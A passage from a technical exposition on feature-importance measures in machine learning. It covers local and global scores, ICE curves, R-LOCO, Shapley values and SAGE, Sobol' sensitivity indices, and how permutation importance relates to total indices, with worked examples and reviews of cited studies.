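The last step in computing a score is to take an expectation over cases, such as the applicants in a lender's data. Some scores also average over which other variables one knows before learning $X_j$.

### From one case to the whole population

Take a single case in the model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ and replace its value $x_1$ by a random draw $\tilde{X}_1$ from the overall distribution. The expected squared change in the prediction is

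$$E\big[4(\tilde{X}_1 - x_1)^2\big] = 4(x_1^2 + 1)$$

The score is 4 for a case with $x_1 = 0$ and 40 for a case with $x_1 = 3$. The average of $x_1^2$ over all cases is 1, so the average score is 8, which equals the shuffling score from before. Researchers call the score of one case local and the average over the whole population global. One can also average over part of the population. The average score is 14.1 for the 16% of cases with $x_1$ above 1, and 5.2 for the 68% with $x_1$ between −1 and 1.

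The global score may therefore describe few cases well. More than two thirds of the cases here have a local score below 8, because a minority with extreme values of $x_1$ raises the average. If $X_1$ is income, an applicant with an average income would learn little from the lender's global score.

### Effects that cancel between cases

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as $X_j$ varies and the case's other values stay fixed. Averaging these curves over all cases gives the partial dependence curve. For the model $x_1x_2$ with independent standard normal inputs, each ICE curve of $X_1$ is a straight line with slope $x_2$. The line rises for half of the cases and falls for the other half, and the partial dependence curve is flat.

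In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) consider such misleadingly flat curves a serious hazard in safety-critical engineering. They therefore measure the standard deviation of each ICE curve and then average the results. For $x_1x_2$, each case's curve has a standard deviation of $|x_2|$, which averages 0.80, while the average curve has a standard deviation of 0. For several classes of models, including those that add and multiply functions of single variables, they prove that their score is never lower than the one from the average curve.

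They also report how much the standard deviation differs between cases. In $2x_1 + x_2$, it doesn't differ, because every curve for $X_1$ has the same slope. In $x_1x_2$, it differs a lot, which shows that the effect of $X_1$ depends on another variable. The number doesn't show which variable, so Palar and colleagues suggest colouring the curves by the value of another variable to find out.

Another measure is the correlation of each curve with the average curve, which shows whether the other variables reverse an effect or only change its size. For example, in the model $x_1(1 + x_2)$ the average curve rises, but the curves fall for the 16% of cases where $x_2$ is below −1. All these measures assume independent inputs, because ICE curves can otherwise include impossible combinations of values.

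### Scores for regions

A model may also use different variables for different cases. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, use this example:

$$f = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

The model has six independent inputs, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The starting score, LOCO (leave out covariates), is the rise in expected loss when a second model is trained without $X_j$. With squared error and ideal models, LOCO gives 1/6 to each of the first four variables, 0 to $X_5$ and 1/3 to $X_6$. The model never uses more than two of the first four variables for the same case, although their equal scores could suggest that it combines all four. Where $x_6$ is negative, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each score 1/3 and $X_3$ and $X_4$ score 0. Where $x_6$ is positive, these scores are swapped.

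Their method, R-LOCO, searches for such regions. For each case, it computes how much the loss rises when each variable is left out, which gives a list of six numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups cases with similar lists, and each group's average list becomes the explanation for all its members. A new case joins the group whose members have the most similar inputs.

They tested R-LOCO on this model and two more complicated models, one with squares and square roots and the other with products of variables. Since they had written the formulas, they knew which k variables entered the prediction for each case, not counting variables like $X_6$ that select the formula. The table gives the share of these k variables that appear in a method's top k, averaged over 50 runs.

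| Method | Sums | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, grouping cases by their inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO (global) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Local Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

R-LOCO did best, and the results with the true regions suggest that most of its errors come from the grouping. However, the models suit the method because they have sharply separated regions and independent inputs.

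The 41% for local Shapley values is hard to explain. These values average a variable's effect on the expected prediction over all orders in which the variables could become known. When $x_6$ is negative, learning $X_1$ before $X_6$ changes the expected prediction by $x_1/2$, because the model uses $X_1$ in only half of all cases. Learning $X_1$ after $X_6$ changes it by $x_1$, so the average is $0.75x_1$. For $X_3$, the two changes are $x_3/2$ and 0, so the average is $0.25x_3$.

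Amoukou and Brunel object that $X_3$ gets credit for a prediction that does not use it, and the calculation confirms this. But ranking the variables by these exact values, without $X_6$, would put the right ones in the top two about 80% of the time. The much lower published figure may therefore be due more to how the values were estimated or ranked than to the definition of the Shapley value.

In a test on two real datasets, they set the variables that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. On the Diabetes data, accuracy fell most with R-LOCO's ranking. On the California data, the same was true for the top three variables, after which a rival regional method did slightly better. The test favours methods that measure a variable's contribution to accuracy, as R-LOCO does.

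They also describe a model on which R-LOCO fails. It returns $x_2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ if $x_1$ is negative. Leaving out either variable raises the squared error by $x_2^2$ in both regions, so the lists look the same and the algorithm can't separate the regions. To remedy this, they add the signed change in the prediction to each list.

### The reference population

A score compares cases with replacement values, and these values come from a population too. The score of 14.1 for cases with $x_1$ above 1 used replacements from the whole population. If the replacements come from the same group of high values, the score falls to 1.6. In general, the score is

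$$4\big[(m - m')^2 + v + v'\big]$$

where m and v are the mean and variance of $X_1$ among the cases to be explained, and m′ and v′ are its mean and variance in the reference population. If $X_1$ is income, the higher score reflects how high earners differ from everyone else, and the lower one how they differ from each other.

The choice of reference can reverse the direction of an effect. *Do not explain without context* gives the example of a model that predicts footballers' market value, applied to a goalkeeper rated 82 for reflexes. When the reference was all players, his reflexes raised the prediction more than any other variable. They raised it less when the reference was all goalkeepers, and lowered it when the reference was the most valuable goalkeepers. Someone advising him on how to increase his value would want the last comparison.

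The same paper examines a loan applicant who defaulted although the model had predicted a medium risk. Monthly income was the most important variable when he was compared with all applicants or only with those who had repaid. When he was compared with other defaulters, payments more than 90 days late and the use of revolving credit mattered more. The paper recommends this last comparison to a bank that wants to know why the model did not predict a higher risk.

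Someone who wants to hide an effect could also tamper with the reference data. In one example with a heart disease model, slight changes to the data left each variable's distribution almost the same, but one variable's partial dependence curve went from a clear rise to no visible trend. An auditor who receives only the curve could not tell that the model had not changed.

### Averaging over what is already known

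How much a variable contributes may also depend on which other variables one already knows. In the running example, the output has a variance of 7.4. Knowing only $X_1$ makes 6.76 of it predictable, knowing only $X_2$ makes 4.84 predictable, and knowing both makes all of it predictable.

| | Learned first | Learned second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 6.76 | 7.4 − 4.84 = 2.56 | 4.66 |
| $X_2$ | 4.84 | 7.4 − 6.76 = 0.64 | 2.74 |
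| Sum | 11.6 | 3.2 | 7.4 |

$X_2$ contributes 65% of the variance if one learns it first, but only 9% if one already knows $X_1$. The information the two variables share accounts for 4.2 of the total variance of 7.4. If one adds up the variables' contributions when each is learned first, this shared information is counted twice, and if one adds up their contributions when each is learned second, it is left out.

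The average in the last column is the Shapley value, the rule for dividing a joint gain that cohort Shapley also uses. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games. Here the players are variables and the gain is predictable variance. In effect, the Shapley value splits the shared 4.2 equally, adding 2.1 to the 2.56 of $X_1$ and to the 0.64 of $X_2$. For d variables the formula is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \big]$$

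The sum runs over all sets S of variables that do not include $X_j$, where |S| is the number of variables in the set and v(S) is the value of knowing them. The weights correspond to revealing the variables in a random order. $X_j$ is equally likely to come at any position, and for each position, all sets of the corresponding size are equally likely to precede it. With ten variables, the sum for each variable has 512 terms, and with 30 it has more than 500 million.

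Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the total, as 4.66 and 2.74 add up to 7.4.
- Symmetry: two variables that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a variable that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- Linearity: if one adds two value functions, such as the losses on two tasks, the Shapley values add up as well.

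Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, turn this rule into a global score called SAGE. Their v(S) is the fall in the expected loss when the model can use the variables in S instead of always predicting the mean. Since a model can't usually run with inputs missing, they average its predictions over the missing inputs, given the known ones:

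$$f_S(x_S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

In the running example, predicting the mean gives an expected squared error of 8.4. Knowing $X_1$ lowers it to 1.64, knowing $X_2$ lowers it to 3.56, and knowing both lowers it to 1. The reductions are again 6.76, 4.84 and 7.4, so the SAGE values are 4.66 and 2.74.

The loss and the predictable variance agree only because the model is exactly right. In the earlier model $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ for the outcome $X_1 + \varepsilon$, the irrelevant $X_2$ raises the expected squared error by 0.25 whether one learns it first or second. Its SAGE value is therefore −0.25, and the negative sign shows the harm that shuffling missed.

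SAGE averages over both orders and cases. One can compute Shapley values for the loss on each case, averaging over orders, and then average those values over cases. Covert and colleagues show that, by linearity, the result equals the SAGE value.

They also compare SAGE with scores that do not average over orders. One such score leaves out one variable at a time to measure what it adds when all the others are present. If two useful variables are perfectly correlated, leaving out either one does not worsen predictions, so both appear unimportant. Another score is a variable's correlation with the outcome, which measures how useful the variable is alone and so understates the importance of variables that are useful only in combination. SAGE assigns importance to the variables in both cases.

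### Credit for an unused variable

Now let the model be $f = 2x_1$ and the outcome $2X_1 + \varepsilon$, with the correlation still at 0.6. $X_1$ alone predicts the whole output variance of 4, and $X_2$ alone predicts 1.44 of it. $X_2$ therefore adds 1.44 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after $X_1$, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.72. $X_1$ gets the remaining 3.28. Almost a fifth of the total goes to a variable that appears in neither the model nor the formula for the outcome.

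Reyero Lobo and colleagues ran nearly this experiment with a trained model, 10,000 cases and 100 repetitions. SAGE gave the unused variable a positive score, which they consider a potential false discovery. Their "minimal axiom" requires a score to be zero exactly when a variable adds no information about the outcome once the others are known. $X_2$ meets this condition, so its score should be 0. Shapley's dummy axiom doesn't require a zero here, because $X_2$ adds something to the empty set. They note that with this value function, a variable gets 0 only if it is independent of both the outcome and all the other variables.

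Reyero Lobo and colleagues also compared a dozen methods on simulated data with ten correlated variables, where the outcome depended on only five. SAGE and two versions of a score that examines each variable alone were the only methods to give an irrelevant variable a clearly positive score. The same methods stood out for the variable "year" in data on bicycle rentals. This is less clearly a mistake, because nobody knows the true relation in real data. They therefore repeated the test with an artificial variable that they knew to be irrelevant, and got the same result.

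Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object to the axioms themselves. A coalition of players can be worth studying in its own right, but most subsets of variables make poor models, and they see no reason why a variable's importance should depend on how it performs in those models. They also see no reason why importance should add up to a total, especially when variables interact. Finally, they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. A LOCO score is easy to explain because it is the rise in expected loss when one drops the variable. With squared error, the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores over all the smaller models that contain the variable, which is much harder to explain.

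They dispute the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated variables. Suppose only $X_1$ affects the outcome, but the data also contain d − 1 exact copies of it. The Shapley value of $X_1$ is then its squared coefficient (for a variance of 1) divided by d, which approaches 0 as the number of copies grows. LOCO is 0 with even one copy. If the outcome instead depends on all the copies but not on $X_1$, $X_1$ still has the same Shapley value as each copy.

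Verdinelli and Wasserman propose other axioms. A score should be zero only if the expected outcome does not depend on the variable, and correlation should not affect it. In a linear model, it should equal the squared coefficient, though they admit that this last requirement is debatable. Their preferred score divides LOCO by the variance of $X_j$ that remains when the other variables are known. In the running example, this gives 2.56/0.64 = 4 for $X_1$ and 0.64/0.64 = 1 for $X_2$, which are the squared coefficients.

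In non-linear models, this score can still depend on the correlation. Removing the dependence completely requires extrapolation, as shuffling does, and Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correction a "Faustian bargain". In one of their simulations, where a large region had almost no data, the fully corrected score was badly biased.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) also aims for scores that are easier to compute and uses Shapley values only as a benchmark in its simulations. Its method transforms the inputs into independent variables and scores those. According to Reyero Lobo and colleagues, this can again inflate the scores of irrelevant inputs.

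Defenders of Shapley values want the shared information to count. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote two of them. Iooss and Prieur wrote in 2019 that the method allocates the joint contribution of a group of inputs to its members, and Williamson and Feng stressed in 2020 that it gives two interchangeable useful variables the same positive value instead of zero. Covert and colleagues accept that an unused variable may get credit and write that this "in some cases may be desirable". In their study of COMPAS, Mase and colleagues wanted race to be able to get credit even if the model did not use it.

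The two sides largely agree on the numbers but disagree about what a score is for. Someone deciding which variables to keep needs the score of 0, because dropping $X_2$ would not make the predictions worse. Someone looking for a substitute for $X_1$ needs the score of 1.44, which is how much $X_2$ can predict alone. The Shapley value of 0.72 is halfway between these scores and answers neither question. It is the natural choice for a reader who wants shares that add up to the total, but reporting the other two numbers beside it would avoid most misunderstandings.

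### Conditional and marginal Shapley values

The unused $X_2$ gets credit because SAGE fills in the missing $X_1$ with values that are plausible given $X_2$, as conditional resampling does. One can instead draw the missing inputs from their overall distribution, as in shuffling. Knowing $X_2$ alone then leaves the average prediction of the model $2x_1$ at 0. $X_2$ adds nothing whether one learns it first or second, so its value is 0.

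| Model | Version | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + x_2$ | conditional | 4.66 | 2.74 |
| $2x_1 + x_2$ | marginal | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| $2x_1$ | conditional | 3.28 | 0.72 |
| $2x_1$ | marginal | 4 | 0 |

Both versions divide the same total, but the marginal one gives more to $X_1$, which has the larger coefficient. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that marginal SAGE satisfies their minimal axiom under common assumptions, but conditional SAGE does not. They warn that the names are confusing, because the marginal version is the one that detects whether a variable adds information beyond the others.

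Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional draws, but their practical algorithm uses marginal ones because conditional distributions are hard to sample from. They acknowledge that the resulting values reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each variable less. A reader therefore has to find out which kind of draw produced a published SAGE value of zero before interpreting it.

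The marginal version has the same weaknesses as shuffling. It can evaluate the model on combinations that never occur, and if $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, its values depend on which copy the model uses. For the models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, it gives 4 to the copy the model uses and 0 to the other, while the conditional version gives each variable 2 in both models.

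## How permutation importance and sensitivity indices are connected

In the running example, conditional resampling gave $X_1$ a score of 5.12, and learning $X_1$ after $X_2$ made another 2.56 of the output's variance predictable. The first number is exactly twice the second, and the corresponding numbers for $X_2$, 1.28 and 0.64, have the same ratio. Under precise conditions, resampling an input and dividing up the output's variance give the same quantity, up to this factor of two.

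### Dividing the variance of the output

Sobol' assumed independent inputs. One can then write any model with a finite output variance as a sum of parts:

$$f(X) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(X_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(X_j, X_k) + \ldots$$

Here $f_0$ is the mean output, $f_j$ is the part that depends on $X_j$ alone, and $f_{jk}$ is what two variables add jointly, beyond their separate parts. The sum continues up to a term with all d variables and has $2^d$ terms. To find them, one starts with the smallest. The part for one variable is $E[f \mid X_j] - f_0$, and the part for two is $E[f \mid X_j, X_k]$ minus the smaller parts. Each term averages to zero over any of its variables, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

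$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(f_j) + \sum_{j<k} \mathrm{Var}(f_{jk}) + \ldots$$

The first-order index of $X_j$ is the variance of its own part, $\mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid X_j])$. The total index, which Homma and Saltelli introduced in 1996, adds up the variances of all terms that contain $X_j$. Once one knows every other variable, only these terms can still vary, so the total index is also

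$$T_j = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_{-j})\big]$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all variables except $X_j$. Analysts usually divide both indices by the output's variance.

The Ishigami function has first-order indices of 0.31, 0.44 and 0. The joint part of the first and third inputs accounts for 0.24 of the variance, so the total indices are 0.56, 0.44 and 0.24. The first-order indices add up to about 0.75 because they leave out the joint part, while the total indices add up to 1.24 because they count it twice, once for each of the two inputs.

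Da Veiga also obtained the first-order index by comparing only the means of the output's distributions with and without knowledge of $X_j$. In the running example, the expected output given $X_1$ is $2X_1 + 0.6X_1 = 2.6X_1$, with variance 2.6² = 6.76. Given $X_2$, it is $2.2X_2$, with variance 4.84. If a model has several outputs, comparing the lists of means by squared distance gives the sum of the outputs' first-order indices.

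### Why resampling gives twice the total index

When the values of all variables except $X_j$ are fixed, the prediction depends only on $X_j$. Conditional resampling draws the replacement $\tilde{X}_j$ from the conditional distribution of $X_j$ given those values, independently of the original value. The original prediction $f$ and the new prediction $\tilde{f}$ are therefore independent draws from the same distribution. They have the same mean and variance $v$, so their expected squared difference is $v + v = 2v$.

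The variance v may differ from one set of fixed values to another. Averaging over all of them gives

$$E\big[(f - \tilde{f})^2\big] = 2\,E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_{-j})\big] = 2T_j$$

This argument does not use the outcome Y, so the result holds whether or not the model is accurate. It also holds for correlated inputs, provided that the replacements come from the correct conditional distribution.

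Permutation importance instead measures the rise in loss. For squared error, this rise equals the mean squared change in the prediction if the model is the true conditional mean $E[Y \mid X]$, so it is also $2T_j$. For a model such as $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where $x_2$ is irrelevant to $Y$, the rise in loss from permuting $x_2$ does not equal $2T_2$.

The running example satisfies both conditions. For a given $X_2$, the term $2X_1$ has a variance of 4 × 0.64 = 2.56, which is half of 5.12.

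The total index measures the variance lost when $X_j$ is redrawn and the other variables are kept. For the first-order index, we instead keep $X_j$ and redraw all the other variables given its value. By the same argument, the mean squared change in the prediction is twice $E[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_j)]$, the variance that remains when only $X_j$ is known. Subtracting half the mean squared change from the output's variance therefore gives the first-order index, which is the variance that $X_j$ explains alone. Keeping $X_1$ and redrawing $X_2$ gives a mean squared change of 1.28, so the first-order index of $X_1$ is $7.4 - 0.64 = 6.76$.

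### What shuffling measures

If the inputs are independent, the distribution of $X_j$ given the others is its overall distribution, so shuffling and conditional resampling are the same. Ordinary permutation importance is then twice the total index. In the running example with a correlation of 0, $X_1$ has a total index of 4 and a permutation importance of 8.

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, credit Gregorutti with establishing this link in 2015. They say machine-learning papers on variable importance had rarely mentioned sensitivity analysis because, until recently, sensitivity analysts concentrated on independent inputs, and the inputs in machine-learning data are seldom independent. Some of this separation remains. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, still describe explainable AI and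 surrogate modelling, which builds fast approximations of slow simulations, as fields that developed largely apart.

With a correlation of 0.6, shuffling still gives $X_1$ a score of 8, but twice its total index is only 5.12. Bénard and colleagues break the shuffling score into three terms. Given the other variables, the real and the shuffled value are still independent, but they no longer have the same distribution. The two predictions can therefore differ in both variance and mean, and the expected square of their difference is the sum of the two variances and the squared gap between the means:

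$$E\big[(f - \tilde{f})^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_{-j})\big] + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{f} \mid X_{-j})\big] + E\big[(E[f \mid X_{-j}] - E[\tilde{f} \mid X_{-j}])^2\big]$$

The first term is the total index. The second, which Bénard and colleagues call the marginal total index, is what the total index would be if $X_j$ were independent of the other variables. The third measures how far shuffling shifts the average prediction, and they find no clear interpretation for it.

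| Term, at a correlation of 0.6 | $X_1$ in $2x_1 + x_2$ | $X_2$ in $2x_1 + x_2$ | $X_1$ in $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total index | 2.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Marginal total index | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift of the mean | 1.44 | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| Shuffling score | 8 | 2 | 2.72 |

If a model is a sum of functions of single variables, the first and third terms add up to the second. Correlation shifts part of the score between the first and third terms without changing their sum, which is why the scores of 8 and 2 did not depend on it. This no longer holds when variables interact. If the correlation in the model $x_1x_2$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the total index of $X_1$ falls from 0.64 to 0.19, but its shuffling score rises from 2.72 to 3.62, even though $X_2$ has become a better substitute for $X_1$.

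The limit also depends on the software. Bénard and colleagues examined four random-forest packages, each with roughly half a million users in 2020, and found three definitions of permutation importance. The package scikit-learn compares the whole forest's error on separate test data before and after shuffling. The package ranger computes the rise in each tree's error on the cases left out of its training, then averages over the trees. Both converge to the sum of all three terms.

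The third version, available in the package randomForestSRC, also shuffles separately for each tree but averages the trees' predictions before computing the error. Each case's new prediction is an average over many replacement values, which removes the randomness of the replacement and therefore the second term. $X_1$ in the running example would score 4 instead of 8. Bénard and colleagues name the tree-by-tree version after Breiman and Cutler, although the procedure in Breiman's 2001 paper, which compares the forest's majority vote with the true class, is closer to the third version.

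The versions can differ in how they rank the variables, as well as by a harmless factor of two. For example, suppose the model $x_1x_2$, with its correlation of 0.6, also has a separate term in an independent variable $X_3$ with a variance of 1.5. The first two versions give 3 to $X_3$ and 2.72 to $X_1$, while the third gives 1.5 to $X_3$ and 1.72 to $X_1$. Someone who switched packages could therefore see a different variable ranked first. A fourth package, randomForest, divides the tree-by-tree score by its standard deviation. Bénard and colleagues consider this questionable because an irrelevant variable can have a standard deviation close to zero and so get a high score.

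The theorem behind these limits assumes that the inputs fill a box in which every combination of values can occur, which rules out extrapolation into regions without data. It also assumes that the true relation is continuous, that the noise is independent of the inputs, and that the trees approach the true relation as the data grow. The normal variables in the running example are unbounded, so the theorem does not strictly cover a forest trained on them. The division into three terms still holds for the exact model because it follows from algebra alone.

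Bénard and colleagues distinguish two uses for the scores. Someone who wants a small set of variables that predicts well should use the total index, because it is low for a variable that others can replace. Someone who wants to discuss all influential variables with experts should keep both members of a correlated pair. They generally consider the shuffling score misleading for both uses because of its third term, but "quite relevant" for the second use if the true relation has no interactions.

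Their own method, the Sobol-MDA, estimates the total index from an existing forest without shuffling. Wherever a tree splits on $X_j$, the algorithm sends each case down both branches, so a case can end up in several leaves. It then predicts the average outcome of the training cases that reach all of the same leaves. The tree's prediction therefore no longer depends on the case's value of $X_j$. The resulting rise in the forest's error, divided by the variance of the outcome, converges to the total index even when the inputs are correlated.

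### Why the shares do not add up to 1

Dividing by the output's variance gives total indices of 0.35 for $X_1$ and 0.09 for $X_2$, compared with first-order indices of 0.91 and 0.65. The first-order indices add up to 1.57 because they count the variables' shared information twice, while the total indices add up to 0.43 because they leave it out.

Independent inputs produce the opposite pattern, as in the Ishigami function. A variable's first-order index can never exceed its total index, and the gap comes entirely from interactions. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the gap to find variables with strong interactions. With correlated inputs, the gap can be very misleading about interactions. In the model $x_1x_2$ with a correlation of about 0.577, both variables have a first-order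 index of 0.5 and a total index of 0.5. Each variable's two indices match, and the first-order indices add up to 1, as they would for a simple sum of independent variables, even though the model is purely an interaction.

Published indices also differ in their denominator. Sensitivity analysts divide by the variance of the model's output, but Bénard and colleagues divide by the variance of the outcome, which includes the noise. In the running example that variance is 8.4, so their total indices would be 0.30 and 0.08. The two conventions agree for a simulation without noise.

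### Retraining without the variable

LOCO, the rise in loss from retraining the model without $X_j$, also leads to the total index. In the running example, the best model without $X_1$ has an expected squared error of 3.56 and the full model has an expected squared error of 1, so the LOCO score of $X_1$ is 2.56.

Conditional resampling raises the loss twice as much as retraining without $X_1$ does. Both remove the information that $X_1$ adds to $X_2$, but resampling also adds noise to the predictions, because the model uses a random value in place of the real one. Averaging the model's predictions over $n$ replacements for each case reduces this noise without retraining. The rise in loss is then $(1 + 1/n)T_j$, which for $X_1$ is 5.12 with one draw, 2.82 with ten and 2.59 with a hundred.

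Reyero Lobo and colleagues collect these results in one theorem for squared error. The theorem also covers the gain in $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. The table applies the theorem to the running example.

| Procedure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | To get the total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left when the other variable is known | 2.56 | 0.64 | no change |
| Rise in loss, one conditional draw | 5.12 | 1.28 | divide by 2 |
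| Rise in loss, predictions averaged over ten draws | 2.82 | 0.70 | multiply by 10/11 |
| Rise in loss after retraining (LOCO) | 2.56 | 0.64 | no change |
| Gain in $R^2$ | 0.30 | 0.08 | multiply by the outcome's variance, 8.4 |

The theorem's opening line incorrectly defines the total index as the average variance of the outcome Y given the other variables. This includes the noise and would give 3.56 for $X_1$. The proof uses the variance of the conditional mean, which gives 2.56 and agrees with the theorem's other lines.

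The factor of two is specific to squared error. Suppose the model returns a normal distribution centered on its prediction and the analyst uses the log loss. A retrained model can widen its distribution to allow for the missing variable, so leaving out $X_1$ raises the expected loss by only 0.63. Conditional resampling keeps the original, narrower distribution and raises the loss by 2.56, about four times as much. For $X_2$ the increases are 0.25 and 0.64. Under this loss, the LOCO score is the mutual information between the outcome and $X_j$ given the other variables.

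Christoph Molnar, whom Reyero Lobo and colleagues quote, objected in 2025 to comparing LOCO with the other scores. Most methods examine one trained model, but LOCO involves several, so in his view it describes the learning algorithm and how training changes when a variable is missing. Retrained models may also differ from the original in ways unrelated to $X_j$. For example, a lender that retrains its model without income may get one that relies more on age, and the LOCO score then compares two ways of judging applicants.

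Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that this difference is real in practice. They reply that the trained models approximate an unknown true relation, and that conditional resampling and retraining estimate the same property of the population. On this view, one should first choose the quantity to estimate and then the procedure that estimates it best.

Their reply depends on the model being close to the true conditional mean. For the flawed model $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, resampling the irrelevant $X_2$ leaves the expected loss unchanged, while retraining an ideal model without $X_2$ lowers it by 0.25. An auditor who has to judge one particular model, including its quirks, has good reason to agree with Molnar.

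### A test with ten correlated inputs

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also used the simulation in which SAGE credited an irrelevant variable to test whether the procedures agree for trained models. Its ten variables are normal and numbered from 0 to 9. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.6, variables two places apart 0.36, and so on. The outcome was

$$Y = X_0 + 2X_1 - X_4^2 + X_7X_8$$

The experiments used gradient boosting models, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. The models were trained on samples of 5,000 cases, and every experiment was repeated at least 50 times with different random seeds.

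Six of the methods were meant to estimate the total index. Two retrained the model, and the other four used conditional draws, either single or averaged. All six gave similar scores for a variable that matters. The results were qualitatively similar with random forests, support vector regression and neural networks, and the conclusions held for samples of 100 to 5,000 cases. The researchers rescaled the scores to make the methods comparable, so the scores agree in relative size, but this does not test the factor of two.

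Because the formula for Y is known, we can calculate the scores the methods should give. The table shows half of each shuffling score so that the two columns would be equal if the inputs were independent.

| Variable | Total index | Half the shuffling score |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1.88 | 4 |
| $X_4$ | 1.44 | 2 |
| $X_0$ | 0.64 | 1 |
| $X_7$ and $X_8$, each | 0.47 | 1.36 |

The two rankings would differ even with a perfect model and unlimited data. $X_0$ ranks above $X_7$ and $X_8$ by the total index but below them by shuffling. $X_0$ is at the end of the row and has only one neighbour, so the other variables predict it less well, which raises its total index. The interaction between $X_7$ and $X_8$ inflates their shuffling scores.

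On the bicycle rental data, the methods that estimate the total index again produced similar values and rankings. The scores from retraining varied more from run to run, probably because each score depends on two separately trained models. One retraining method, which also splits the data between the two models, varied so much that the researchers left it out of the plot. They therefore consider rankings from retraining less reliable in practice, even though retraining estimates the same index.

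### Total indices for the regions of an image

An image classifier takes thousands of strongly correlated pixels as input, so Fel and colleagues created new variables to use with indices designed for independent ones. They divided an image into an 11 × 11 grid and independently gave each of the 121 regions a random number between 0 and 1. A region keeps its pixels if its number is 1, becomes a uniform colour such as black if it is 0, and is faded for values in between. These 121 numbers are the variables, and the classifier's score for one class is the output.

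Their procedure applies the identity directly. They draw two sets of 32 random masks. For each region, they copy the first set, replace only that region's numbers with those from the second set, and run the classifier again. Half the mean squared change in the class score, divided by the score's variance, estimates the region's total index. Sensitivity analysts call this the Jansen estimator. With 121 regions, it takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs per image, about half the 8,000 used by RISE, then the leading black-box method, which averages random masks weighted by the classifier's scores.

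The independence holds only for the masks. The indices describe how the classifier reacts to partly faded versions of one picture, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Because of the squaring, they also don't show whether a region raises or lowers the score. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which takes its sign from the change in the score when the region is blacked out.

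One test removed pixels in order of importance and tracked the classifier's score on 2,000 images. A faster fall in the score gives a lower number and means that the explanation found pixels the classifier uses.

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Masking one region at a time | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
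| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

The total index did better than the other black-box methods on all four networks. Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network's internals, did better than the total index on three, so the abstract's claim to surpass such methods holds here for only one network. Ranking regions by masking them one at a time did worse than ranking them at random. This may be because a classifier can still recognise a cat with one eye covered, and fail only when other parts are missing too.

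A second test counted how often the most important pixel lay inside a box that people had drawn around the object. On the COCO images with a ResNet50 network, the total index scored 57.3% and took 6.4 seconds per image, while RISE scored 54.7% and took 13.2 seconds. Grad-CAM, another method that uses the network's internals, also scored 57.3% and took 0.015 seconds.

On film reviews, where the masks removed whole words, the order of the methods changed. Removing the most important words first lowered the score of the language model BERT to 0.531 when words were ranked by deleting them one at a time, but only to 0.662 when they were ranked by the total index and 0.598 by its signed version. Fel and colleagues blame the masks, which deleted half of the words on average and often removed the few that decided the verdict. When they deleted far fewer words, the result improved to 0.527. The index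 changed because it depends on the distribution of the variables, which the analyst chooses when the variables are artificial.

These benchmarks date from 2021, and the method's first author later became more sceptical. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that in tests with users, heat maps of this kind were good enough to reveal biases in simple cases but did little to help people understand models in complex ones. One explanation he considers is that a heat map shows which parts of an input matter to a model but not what the model detects in them. He therefore turned to methods that first extract concepts from a network and then estimate how important each concept is. He argues that the second step implicitly uses the same kind of importance score.

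## Estimating the score and its uncertainty

We could calculate the scores of 8 and 2 exactly because we knew the true relation and the distribution of the inputs. An analyst usually has only a trained model and a table of cases, and has to estimate the score from them.

### Permutation importance step by step

The standard algorithm for one variable $X_j$ has five steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and hold out n other cases with known outcomes.
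2. Compute the model's average loss on the held-out cases. This is the baseline.
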